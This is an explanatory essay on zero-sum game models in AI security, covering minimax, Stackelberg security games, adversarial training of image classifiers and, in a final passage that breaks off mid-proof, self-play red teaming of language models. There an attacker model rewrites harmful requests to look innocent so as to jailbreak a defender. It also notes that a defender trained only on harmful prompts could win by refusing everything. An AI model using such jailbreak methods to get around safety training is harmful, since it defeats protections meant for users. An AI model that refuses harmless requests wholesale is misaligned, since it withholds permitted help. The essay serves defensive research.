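# Zero-sum games in AI security: when the attacker-defender model holds and when it misleads

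## What does it mean to treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Its simplest model of conflict is the zero-sum game, in which two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum because every chip one player wins comes from the other. A sale usually isn't, because buyer and seller can both benefit. Game theorists call games without the zero-sum restriction general-sum.

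AI security researchers often borrow the zero-sum model. The defender may be a company guarding its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, a mail provider running a spam classifier, or a developer who has trained a language model to refuse dangerous requests. The attacker tries to get past the protection. An analyst who models this contest as a zero-sum game can get a definite answer about how much protection to put where, but the answer depends on assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

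The approach is older than computer security. *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value* (Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1949), written at RAND, the American military research institute, works out optimal attack and defence when each side knows the other's capacities but not its choice of strategy. *The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), by a RAND administrator, explains the theory to lay readers using only arithmetic, and its methods are enough to solve the small example below.

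### A game with two assets and one monitor

Suppose a company has two things worth stealing, its model weights and its customer logs, and a single monitor that can watch only one at a time. The company loses 6 if the weights are stolen and 3 if the logs are, in arbitrary units. The attacker tries to steal one of the two. If the monitor is watching that asset, the theft fails and neither side gains or loses anything. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

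| | Attacker goes for the weights | Attacker goes for the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the weights | 0 | 3 |
| Monitor on the logs | 6 | 0 |

This two-asset game is zero-sum because each number is both the defender's loss and the attacker's gain. A zero-sum game need not be fair, and in this one the defender can only lose or break even. Williams suggests thinking of such games as situations that a player would never enter voluntarily but, once in, wants to get through with the smallest possible loss. Williams also points out that adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, leaves the best way of playing unchanged. An attacker who could sell the weights for 60 and the logs for 30 would therefore play the same way.

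A pure strategy is a choice made with certainty, such as keeping the monitor on the weights. A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff for whatever the other player does. In this game, the best responses form a cycle. If the monitor is on the weights, the attacker should take the logs. If the attacker is going for the logs, the monitor should be there, and then the attacker should switch to the weights.

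A cautious defender can avoid this circular reasoning by assuming that the opponent, as Williams puts it, "may be peeking over his shoulder". The worst loss is 3 with the monitor on the weights and 6 with it on the logs, so the best pure strategy guarantees a loss of no more than 3. The attacker, reasoning in the same way, can guarantee nothing, because either target might be the watched one. In some games the two guarantees are equal, which is called a saddle-point, and both sides should play the pure strategies that produce it. Here there is no saddle-point, because the attacker's guarantee is 0 and the defender's is 3.

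### Solving it

Mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, close the gap. For example, the defender could watch the weights with probability *p* and the logs the rest of the time.

An attack on the weights succeeds only when the monitor is on the logs, so it costs the defender 6(1 − *p*) on average. An attack on the logs costs 3*p*. Raising *p* makes the first number smaller and the second larger, so the worse of the two is at its lowest where they are equal:

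6(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

At *p* = 2/3, the defender's expected loss is 2 from either attack. Moving *p* in either direction increases the expected loss from one of them. At *p* = 0.8 a raid on the logs has an expected loss of 2.4, and at *p* = 0.5 a raid on the weights has an expected loss of 3, so a fair coin does no better than always monitoring the weights. Watching the weights two-thirds of the time is the defender's minimax strategy, which minimises the worst-case expected loss.

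The attacker's best strategy can be calculated the same way. Suppose the attacker goes for the weights with probability *q*. The attacker's expected gain is 3(1 − *q*) if the monitor is on the weights and 6*q* if it is on the logs. Both equal 2 when *q* = 1/3. The attacker can therefore secure 2 on average, and the defender can hold the average to 2, so the value of the game, which is the expected loss when both sides play optimally, is 2.

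The attacker goes for the cheaper asset twice as often because the defender mostly watches the expensive one.

Each side's mixture leaves the other indifferent between its two moves, and Williams recommends this as a check on the arithmetic: if a supposed solution gives different averages against the opponent's two pure strategies, it is wrong. (The check belongs to games without a saddle-point, and his shortcut for finding the odds gives false answers in games that have one.) Writing the expected loss as a single formula shows both indifferences at once. The loss is 6*q*(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *q*), which rearranges to

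2 − 9(*p* − 2/3)(*q* − 1/3).

If the defender sets *p* to 2/3, the second term is zero and the loss is 2 for any *q*. The same is true for any *p* if the attacker sets *q* to 1/3. When both sides play these strategies, neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

At equilibrium, both targets give the attacker the same expected payoff, but the attacker still has a reason to keep to the one-third probability, because any other would let the defender gain by changing *p*. The defender would gain by raising *p* if the attacker's probability were above one-third and by lowering *p* if it were below.

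The drawback of this safety is that the defender may not benefit when the attacker plays badly. Suppose the attacker always goes for the logs. A defender who knew this would leave the monitor there and lose nothing, whereas the minimax defender still loses 2 on average. In a two-by-two game with no saddle-point, a minimax defender never gains from the attacker's mistakes. In larger games, the defender sometimes does. Suppose the company also has a third asset, a folder of internal slides worth 1. The defender should not monitor it at all, because an attacker who takes it unopposed gets only 1, while each of the other two targets yields 2 on average. An attacker who goes for the slides anyway has made a mistake, and the defender loses 1 instead of 2 without changing strategy.

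The value of 2 is also only an average, and the company never loses exactly that amount. When both sides play their equilibrium strategies, the theft fails in four cases out of nine, the company loses the logs in another four, and it loses the weights in the remaining one. Williams assumes a player with enough assets to absorb these fluctuations. A firm that could not survive a single theft of its weights does not fit that assumption, so we would have to raise the 6 to reflect how bad the theft would be for that firm. But Williams warned that once both players measure payoffs by their actual preferences, gains and losses will probably stop being equal and opposite.

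### The minimax theorem

That the two guarantees met at 2 was no accident of the numbers. John von Neumann proved in 1928, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), that they always meet in a two-player zero-sum game where each side has finitely many pure strategies. If *L*(*p*, *q*) stands for the defender's expected loss when the defender plays the mixed strategy *p* and the attacker plays *q*, then

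$$\min_p \max_q L(p,q) = \max_q \min_p L(p,q).$$

On the left, the defender chooses a mixture first and the attacker responds with the attack that does the most damage. On the right, the attacker chooses first and the defender responds. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and the number they share is called the value of the game.

The defender therefore has a strategy that keeps the expected loss at or below the value of the game whatever the attacker does, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. It also does not matter who moves first, provided both sides may randomise. With pure strategies, moving second is an advantage. In the two-asset game, the company loses 3 if it has to fix the monitor in one place and the attacker sees where, but loses nothing if the attacker has to pick a target and the company sees which. With mixed strategies, the company's expected loss is 2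 in either order.

The result depends on what the second mover is allowed to see. In the definition in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022), the other player may know the probabilities but not the pure strategy drawn. The company could therefore publish its two-thirds rule without losing anything. But if the attacker learned each day where the monitor was, they would take the logs on two days out of three and the weights on the third, for an average of 4. That is twice the value of the game, and worse for the company than if it had never randomised.

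The usual modern proof uses linear programming, the branch of optimisation in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. In the two-asset game, the defender wants to make a number *v* as small as possible subject to two constraints, 6(1 − *p*) ≤ *v* and 3*p* ≤ *v*. Adding one-third of the first constraint to two-thirds of the second cancels the terms in *p* and leaves 2 ≤ *v*, so no choice of *p* can push the guarantee below 2. The weights, one-third and two-thirds, are the attacker's equilibrium probabilities. This holds in general because the attacker's problem is the dual of the defender's. Any solution to one puts a limit on the other, and the duality theorem of linear programming establishes that the two limits coincide.

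When George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Von Stengel shows that the standard argument deriving duality from the minimax theorem had a gap, but security relies on the opposite derivation, which is straightforward.

The restriction to finite games matters. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a zero-sum game that has no value, in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. When an attacker can vary an input continuously, we therefore need a separate argument that the game has a value.

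### Committing first

Many defences are in place before the attack begins. For example, a company installs its monitoring, and an attacker studies it before acting. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and a follower observes that strategy and responds. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) analyse a version with a finite set of assets, in which the defender commits to a probability of protecting each asset and the attacker then chooses its best response.

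The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits first and the attacker observes and best-responds, breaking ties in the defender's favour. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain that the tie-breaking rule is mostly technical, since the optimal commitment may not be well defined without it, and that the defender can generally shift the probabilities slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer the reply the defender wants. In a zero-sum game the rule makes no difference, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

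Committing to a mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts in a zero-sum game, but it can help a great deal in a general-sum game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows how with a small example. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two move at the same time, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can bind herself to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. If she instead commits to playing Down 51 per cent of the time and Up the other 49, Right is still the follower's best reply and her average rises to 2.49. At an even split the follower is indifferent, and the leader averages 2.5 if the follower still plays Right.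 Announcing Down without being bound to it would achieve nothing, because the leader would always want to switch to Up and the follower knows it.

### Why analysts like zero-sum games

The zero-sum model is appealing partly because several definitions of a good strategy that differ in general coincide in zero-sum games. A defender's minimax strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy and a strong Stackelberg strategy, so an analyst can recommend it without first deciding how cautious the defender is or whether the attacker can observe the defender's probabilities.

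In a general-sum game the analyst does have to decide. Conitzer's example separates the Stackelberg answer from the Nash answer. Korzhyk and colleagues separate the Nash answer from the cautious one with a game of three targets that are all equally attractive to the attacker, while the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching the attacker at the first, second or third and nothing otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium the defender covers each target a third of the time, since this is what keeps the attacker's best option as poor as possible. A defender who cares only about her own worst case covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 instead. That secures her 6/11 on average wherever the attacker goes, against only 1/3 from equal coverage. (Their paper uses "minimax" for the strategy that minimises the attacker's payoff. In a zero-sum game this is the same as minimising the defender's own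 worst loss, and in this game it is not.)

Equilibria of a zero-sum game are also interchangeable, meaning that the defender's strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker's from another together form an equilibrium with the same payoffs. Suppose the folder of slides were worth exactly 2. The attacker would then have infinitely many equilibrium strategies. One ignores the slides, and another targets the slides half the time, the logs a third of the time and the weights a sixth of the time. The defender doesn't need to guess which one the attacker will use, because watching the weights two-thirds of the time and the logs one-third is optimal against all of them. In general-sum games, equilibria need not be interchangeable. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left and also if both keep right, but they collide if one follows the first equilibrium and the other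 follows the second.

Zero-sum games are also easier to solve computationally than general-sum games. A company with a thousand assets can write one constraint for each asset, as in the two-constraint problem above, and give the problem to a standard solver. Any linear programme can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Conitzer reports no known polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria of general-sum games, and the problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD, which computer scientists take as a strong sign that no such algorithm exists. Stackelberg strategies are easier to find. One can solve a separate linear programme for each possible reply by the follower and keep the best result, or combine them all into one larger programme. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) uses a single linear programme to find both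 the leader's best mixed commitment and a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game between two firms with fleets of driverless taxis.

These properties do not always hold in general-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria are still interchangeable in a broad class of general-sum security games, where each attacker picks one target and extra coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. An analyst who drops the zero-sum assumption has to establish such properties case by case.

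### A description of the attacker, or a limit on the damage

Someone who models attack and defence as a zero-sum game may be making either of two claims, and much of the disagreement about the model comes from confusing them.

The first is a description, in which the analyst holds that the attacker gains what the defender loses, at least up to a change of units. The solution is then partly a forecast that attackers of this kind will go for the weights a third of the time and the logs two-thirds of the time. This claim can be false, and there are good reasons to doubt it in many settings. Korzhyk and colleagues cite work on terrorism by the risk analyst Vicki Bier, who notes that an attacker's payoff can depend on the cost of mounting the attack or on a target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Records of attempted break-ins would be direct evidence for or against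 the claim.

The second is a worst-case calculation, which requires no claim about the attacker's motives. The table contains only the defender's losses, and imagining an opponent who wants to maximise them is a way to find the most damaging reply to each defence. Conitzer introduces the cautious strategy in the same way, through a player who assumes that her opponent will find whatever is worst for her. In the two-asset game, watching the weights two-thirds of the time keeps the expected loss from any one attack at or below 2. This holds for any attacker, including one who values the logs more than the weights. The attacker's probabilities of one-third and two-thirds serve only to prove that no defence can guarantee an expected loss below 2, and they no longer predict what an attacker will do.

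The worst-case reading still assumes that the loss figures are right, the monitor works, the day's draw stays secret, and the table lists every attack that matters. It can also lead to avoidable losses. If the company's only real adversary wants customer data and has no use for model weights, the company could leave the monitor on the logs and lose nothing. With the minimax strategy, it would still lose 2 per attack, because on some days the monitor would be guarding the weights instead.

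The same evidence can therefore affect the two claims differently. If attackers turned out not to want what the defender fears losing, the forecast would fail. The limit of 2 would still hold, although the company might reasonably ask whether it was still worth paying for. If there turned out to be a third way in that the table left out, neither claim would hold.

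## How is an attack on a classifier written as a zero-sum game?

The minimax theorem covers only games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. An attacker who can adjust every pixel of a photograph has infinitely many, and so does a developer who can adjust every parameter of a neural network. Researchers still model this contest as a zero-sum game, but they have had to work out separately whether it has a value and whether randomising helps.

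A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "cat" and "truck" for photographs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers define "slightly" by setting a limit, ε, on the size of the change. In most of the experiments below, the attacker may shift each colour value in the image by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

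The robust training problem is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *θ* is the classifier's parameters, *f* is the label the classifier gives, and *δ* is the attacker's change. The term in the middle is 1 if the classifier mislabels the changed image and 0 otherwise. For each image, the attacker looks for a permitted change that produces a 1. The average over all images is the error rate under attack, and the defender looks for the parameters that minimize it.

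The defender chooses one *θ* for all images, while the attacker can choose a different *δ* for each. The attacker's payoff is the error rate and the defender's is its negative, so the game is zero-sum. As in the Stackelberg games described earlier, the defender moves first and the attacker studies the result. The formula limits the defender to pure strategies because its solution is a single set of parameters. It doesn't cover changes larger than ε, such as a sticker on a road sign.

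### Training against an attacker

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation standard and traced it back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximum is the problem of attacking a given network, and the outer minimum is the problem of training a robust one. Adversarial training alternates between the two. The developer alters a batch of training images to fool the current network, adjusts the parameters to do better on the altered images, and repeats with the next batch.

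Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that each increase the network's loss, and brings it back within the limit ε whenever a step exceeds it. PGD finds a nearby peak in the loss, which may not be the highest. To test whether other peaks were much higher, they restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that a few isolated higher peaks might exist.

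Under the strongest attack they tried, their best network correctly labelled 46 per cent of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The figure for handwritten digits was more than 89 per cent.

### Why one classifier may not be enough

In the two-asset game, the company did better by randomising than by leaving the monitor in one place. A defender could randomise here too, by training several classifiers and drawing one at random for each input. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) uses an example on the number line to show how this can help.

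Half of the data is at 0 and labeled "minus". A quarter is at −1 and a quarter at 1, both labeled "plus". The attacker can move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, Left and Right. Left classifies points below −1/2 as "plus" and all others as "minus". Right classifies points above 1/2 as "plus" and all others as "minus". With no attacker, each misclassifies a quarter of the data, because Left gets the points at 1 wrong and Right gets the points at −1 wrong.

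Under attack, both classifiers misclassify every point. Against Left, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1, where Left outputs "plus", and the points at −1 to 0, where Left outputs "minus". Left already misclassifies the points at 1 without an attack. The mirror-image attack works against Right. The adversarial risk, the error rate under the best attack, is therefore 1 for both.

Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still fool both classifiers on every plus point by moving it to 0, where both answer "minus". The attacker can move a minus point in either direction, but each move fools only one of the two classifiers, so the attack works half the time. The adversarial risk is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

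With the plus points gone, what remains is a two-by-two game over the points at 0. The numbers are error rates.

| | Attacker moves zeros to −1 | Attacker moves zeros to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses Left | 1 | 1/2 |
| Defender uses Right | 1/2 | 1 |

Like the two-asset game, this game has no saddle point. If the attacker always moved the zeros to 1, the defender could use Left every time and cut the error rate to 1/2. If the attacker also tosses a coin, the defender can no longer lower the error rate this way, and the two coin-toss strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium with value 3/4.

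However, the example compares only these two classifiers. A classifier that labelled every point "minus" would get only the plus points wrong, for an adversarial risk of 1/2 without randomising. No classifier can do better, because an attacker can move all the points to 0, which puts equal numbers of both labels in the same place. So the coin helps only because the defender is restricted to Left and Right. Real developers are also restricted, to the networks they can train, but the example doesn't show how much they would gain from a mixture.

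Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) had already asked in *Randomization matters* whether the game has a pure equilibrium, with a single classifier and a single attack. The answer depends on whether the attacker is penalised for pointless moves. In a simple example, the data for the two labels form overlapping bell curves, with the classifier's boundary halfway between them. Without a penalty, the attacker can shift every point towards the boundary by the full ε. Both curves then move inwards by the same amount and the best boundary stays where it was, so neither side has a reason to change.

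This equilibrium disappears if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for each point moved, perhaps because every move adds to the risk of detection. The attacker then moves only the correctly labelled points that can cross the boundary, those within ε of it. On the side the classifier labels "plus", this removes the plus points from a strip next to the boundary but leaves the minus points, which the classifier was already getting wrong. The defender's best response is to relabel the strip "minus", but that changes the boundary, so the attacker's old moves are no longer the best ones. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists in the two-label game with this penalty, or with one that grows with the distance moved. They count the penalty in both sides' payoffs, which keeps the game zero-sum. They also prove that for any single classifier there is a mixture of classifiers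 with a better worst case.

Meunier and colleagues then settled what happens when both sides randomise. Let *μ* be the defender's probability distribution over classifiers. Let *Q* be the data after the attacker has moved each point, possibly at random, by no more than ε. Writing *ℓ* for the loss, they prove that

$$\inf_\mu \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,(x,y))] \;=\; \max_Q \inf_\mu \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,(x,y))].$$

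This is von Neumann's equation for infinitely many strategies, with "inf" in place of "min" because the defender may be able to get as close as she likes to the best value without reaching it. The difference between the two sides of the equation is called the duality gap, and it is zero by the theorem. The proof relies on the expected loss being linear in each player's probabilities, as it is in the two-asset game.

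The theorem requires the loss to be measurable, non-negative and below some fixed ceiling for every classifier and input. The loss must also be upper semicontinuous in the input, which roughly means that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value. Meunier and colleagues verify that the error count in a two-label problem meets these conditions, provided that a tie counts as an error and the classifier's score varies continuously with the input, as it does in ordinary neural networks. Under these conditions, there are pairs of strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, and there is an exact equilibrium if the defender mixes a finite set of classifiers.

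If the attacker knows the probabilities with which the defender picks each classifier, it always has a best response that moves each point to one definite place. Only an attacker who has to move first, without seeing the classifier, gains from randomising. The defender may need to randomise because the attacker sees the probabilities. The protection also depends on hiding which classifier the defender has drawn, and an attacker who can send the same input many times may be able to get around that.

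Even when the duality gap is zero, a mixture may not be much better than the best single network, and experiments disagree about the size of the gain. Pinot and colleagues reported 55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a mixture, against 42 per cent for ordinary adversarial training, in their own tests against an attack adapted to the mixture. A year later, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks and found an improvement of just over 1 per cent. Training two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long. Meunier and colleagues thought the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions. I would still put more weight on their smaller figure because they used a stronger attack, with 100 steps and five restarts.

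In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for the search with an algorithm that adjusts the networks and their probabilities together. They proved that an idealised, continuous-time version converges to a mixed equilibrium. The proof does not cover the algorithm that runs on a computer, which takes discrete steps with a limited number of networks.

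Randomising a classifier can also help when the people being classified are not trying to cause errors. In strategic classification, people adjust their own data to get a favourable decision, such as approval for a loan. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which the best randomised classifier beats the best deterministic one, and warns that existing regulations may restrict the use of randomised classifiers in some areas.

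### The loss that training really uses

Both theorems can handle the error count, but developers can't train on it directly. A tiny change to a network's parameters almost never flips a label, so the error count is flat nearly everywhere and gives gradient methods no slope to follow. Developers therefore use a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the error. The usual one is cross-entropy, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. (Cross-entropy has no ceiling, so Meunier and colleagues' theorem applies to it only if something else keeps it bounded.)

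Cross-entropy suits the defender because it puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the network gets an image wrong, some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct label's probability *p* is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore at least 1 for every error, and it is never negative, so its average is at least the error rate. A defender who lowers this average also lowers the highest possible error rate.

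For the attacker, however, raising an upper limit on the error does not necessarily cause an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two possible outputs, which we can work out for ten labels. Suppose one change to an image leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.11, one other label with 0.09 and the remaining eight with 0.10 each. The network still classifies the image correctly, although the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. A second change gives the correct label 0.49 and another label 0.51. The network now gets the image wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose the first change, which does not cause an error.

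Robey and colleagues give a small classifier in which the attack that raises cross-entropy most leaves the label unchanged, while another attack changes it. An input is a point (*x*₁, *x*₂), and the scores for the three labels are −*x*₂, −*x*₁ and *x*₁. The attacker starts at (0, −1), where the first label is correct and the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and can move up to 0.8 in any direction. Within that range, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the first label still has the highest score. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The third label now has the highest score, so the attack succeeds, although cross-entropy is only 0.92.

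A low enough surrogate loss does guarantee robustness on an image. If no permitted change can raise the cross-entropy to 0.69, the correct label always keeps more than half the probability and every attack fails. Mądry and colleagues made the same general argument about small adversarial losses, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness. But networks trained on CIFAR-10 don't get near this level on many images. When the worst cross-entropy is 2.21, we can't tell from it whether any change causes an error, and training on the change that produced it may not fix one that does. PGD may also fail to find the change with the highest loss, so even a low measured loss doesn't prove that every attack fails.

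Their remedy is to give the two sides different objectives. Writing *s*(*x*)ⱼ for the network's score for label *j*, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\ell(s_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\,\big[s_\theta(x+\delta)_j-s_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

This is a bilevel problem, in which the solution to one optimisation problem appears inside another. The attacker maximises the lead of the strongest wrong label over the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network makes an error. In the ten-label example, the leads are −0.01 and 0.02, so the attacker now picks the second change, which causes an error. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the changed images. The two objectives no longer add up to zero, so the training game is general-sum.

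But the contest over errors is still zero-sum. Robey and colleagues also write the original problem in bilevel form and note that it "still constitutes a zero-sum game". They criticize the game that developers use in its place, where both sides compete over cross-entropy. They do not claim that human attackers want something other than errors. The attacker in their formulation is a training procedure, and they change its objective so that it finds the worst case of the zero-sum game more reliably.

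The Best Targeted Attack (BETA) runs a separate search for each wrong label, taking gradient steps that increase that label's lead while staying within ε, and then keeps the result with the largest lead. With ten labels, this means nine searches per image.

Robey and colleagues used BETA to train a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, and compared it with networks trained by PGD and by two refinements of adversarial training called TRADES and MART. They tested each network against five attacks. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any of them, first for the version that did best on held-out images during training and then for the final version.

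| Training method | Accuracy without attack (%) | Lowest under attack, best version (%) | Lowest under attack, final version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The last column shows the clearest difference. The networks trained by the other methods lost between 2 and 4 points of robust accuracy as training went on, a problem known as robust overfitting, while the BETA networks lost almost none. Robey and colleagues attribute the overfitting to training with the wrong surrogate. The results fit that explanation, but they come from one small network and one dataset. BETA training also takes considerably more computation.

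A developer can avoid most of the overfitting by keeping the best version of the classifier from training, but then BETA's advantage nearly disappears. With ten steps, BETA is 0.7 points ahead of PGD and half a point behind MART, although it is more accurate than both when there is no attack. So correcting the attacker's objective seems to make training more stable without making the classifier much harder to fool.

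BETA also works as a test of robustness. On nine leading robust networks, its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 points of those from AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, and BETA ran about five times faster on average. However, one of those four attacks, given the same number of steps as BETA, matched or slightly beat it on all nine networks.

### How robust classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary classifiers to measure how much less accurate they are when nobody is attacking. The table shows the most robust model for CIFAR-10, for CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 categories, and for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On ImageNet, the attacker may shift each colour value by only 4 steps.

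| Dataset | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Same model without attack (%) | Best ordinary model without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack has risen from 46 per cent in 2017 to about 75 per cent. The real improvement is probably larger, because AutoAttack is a harder test than the attacks used in 2017. But changes that people can barely see still cause errors on about 18 per cent of the images, on top of the 6 per cent that the model gets wrong without an attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so it may miss later progress.

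Only part of the lost accuracy comes from adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use better architectures. Across all the CIFAR-10 models with the 8-step limit, Bunzel found an average gap of 12.0 points to the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points to an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The second figure is approximate because he had to substitute a related architecture for about half of the models on the leaderboard.

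Larger models may be more robust. Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the attacks' success rate by 13.4 per cent on average, compared with 3.2 per cent for a tenfold increase in training data. Most of his attacks, which include masks and changes of style, fall outside the ε limit, so his results can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's.

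The zero-sum game leaves out the accuracy that a robust model loses when there is no attack. Its payoff is the error rate when the attacker can change every image, but most systems receive mainly ordinary inputs. Suppose a company must choose between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, and that the ordinary one gets every attacked image wrong. If a share *a* of the images come from attackers, the robust model's accuracy is 93.6 − 18.3*a* per cent and the ordinary model's is 99.5 − 99.5*a* per cent. The two are equal when *a* is about 7 per cent. Below that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall, even though it does worse under the zero-sum payoff, and the company should prefer the robust one only if the mistakes that attackers cause do more harm than the others.

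## Should language-model red teaming be trained as a zero-sum game?

Robey and colleagues trained a steadier image classifier by giving attack and defence different objectives. Researchers disagree about whether to do the same for language models. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training, and red teaming means attacking one's own model to find jailbreaks before others do. A second language model can write the attacks.

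Developers usually look for attacks on a fixed model, retrain the model to resist them, and repeat. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning instead train the attacker and the defender at the same time, but they differ on the payoffs. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the game zero-sum and derives a safety guarantee from it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum payoff trains the attacker to do the wrong thing.

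### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a self-play method from Liu and colleagues, one language model acts as both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. As attacker, the model rewrites the seed so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. As defender, it replies to the rewritten prompt without access to the seed. In both roles, the model can first reason in text hidden from the other role.

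A separate classifier, WildGuard, then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Reinforcement learning uses these labels to make high-scoring text more likely in each role. The harmless seeds are necessary because a defender trained only on harmful prompts could win by refusing everything.

The core reward has two parts. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of the total. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use the same two parts in a related method, with sizes of 1 and 0.5, which give the defender these rewards:

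| | Harmless answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless request | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With these sizes, every safe reply gets a positive reward and every harmful reply gets a negative one. If the refusal part were the larger of the two, the defender would get a positive reward for a harmful answer to a harmless request.

### The guarantee at equilibrium

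The theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns a simplified game. An unsafe reply scores −1, a bare refusal scores 0, and other safe replies score between 0 and 1 depending on their quality. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the score. By the theorem, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe if the two sides are at a Nash equilibrium. The proof takes three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. Since no change of strategy helps the defender at equilibrium, the value of the game to the defender, *V*, is at least 0.
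2. The attacker could send any single prompt every time. No change of strategy helps the attacker either, so no prompt can bring the defender's average score below *V*.
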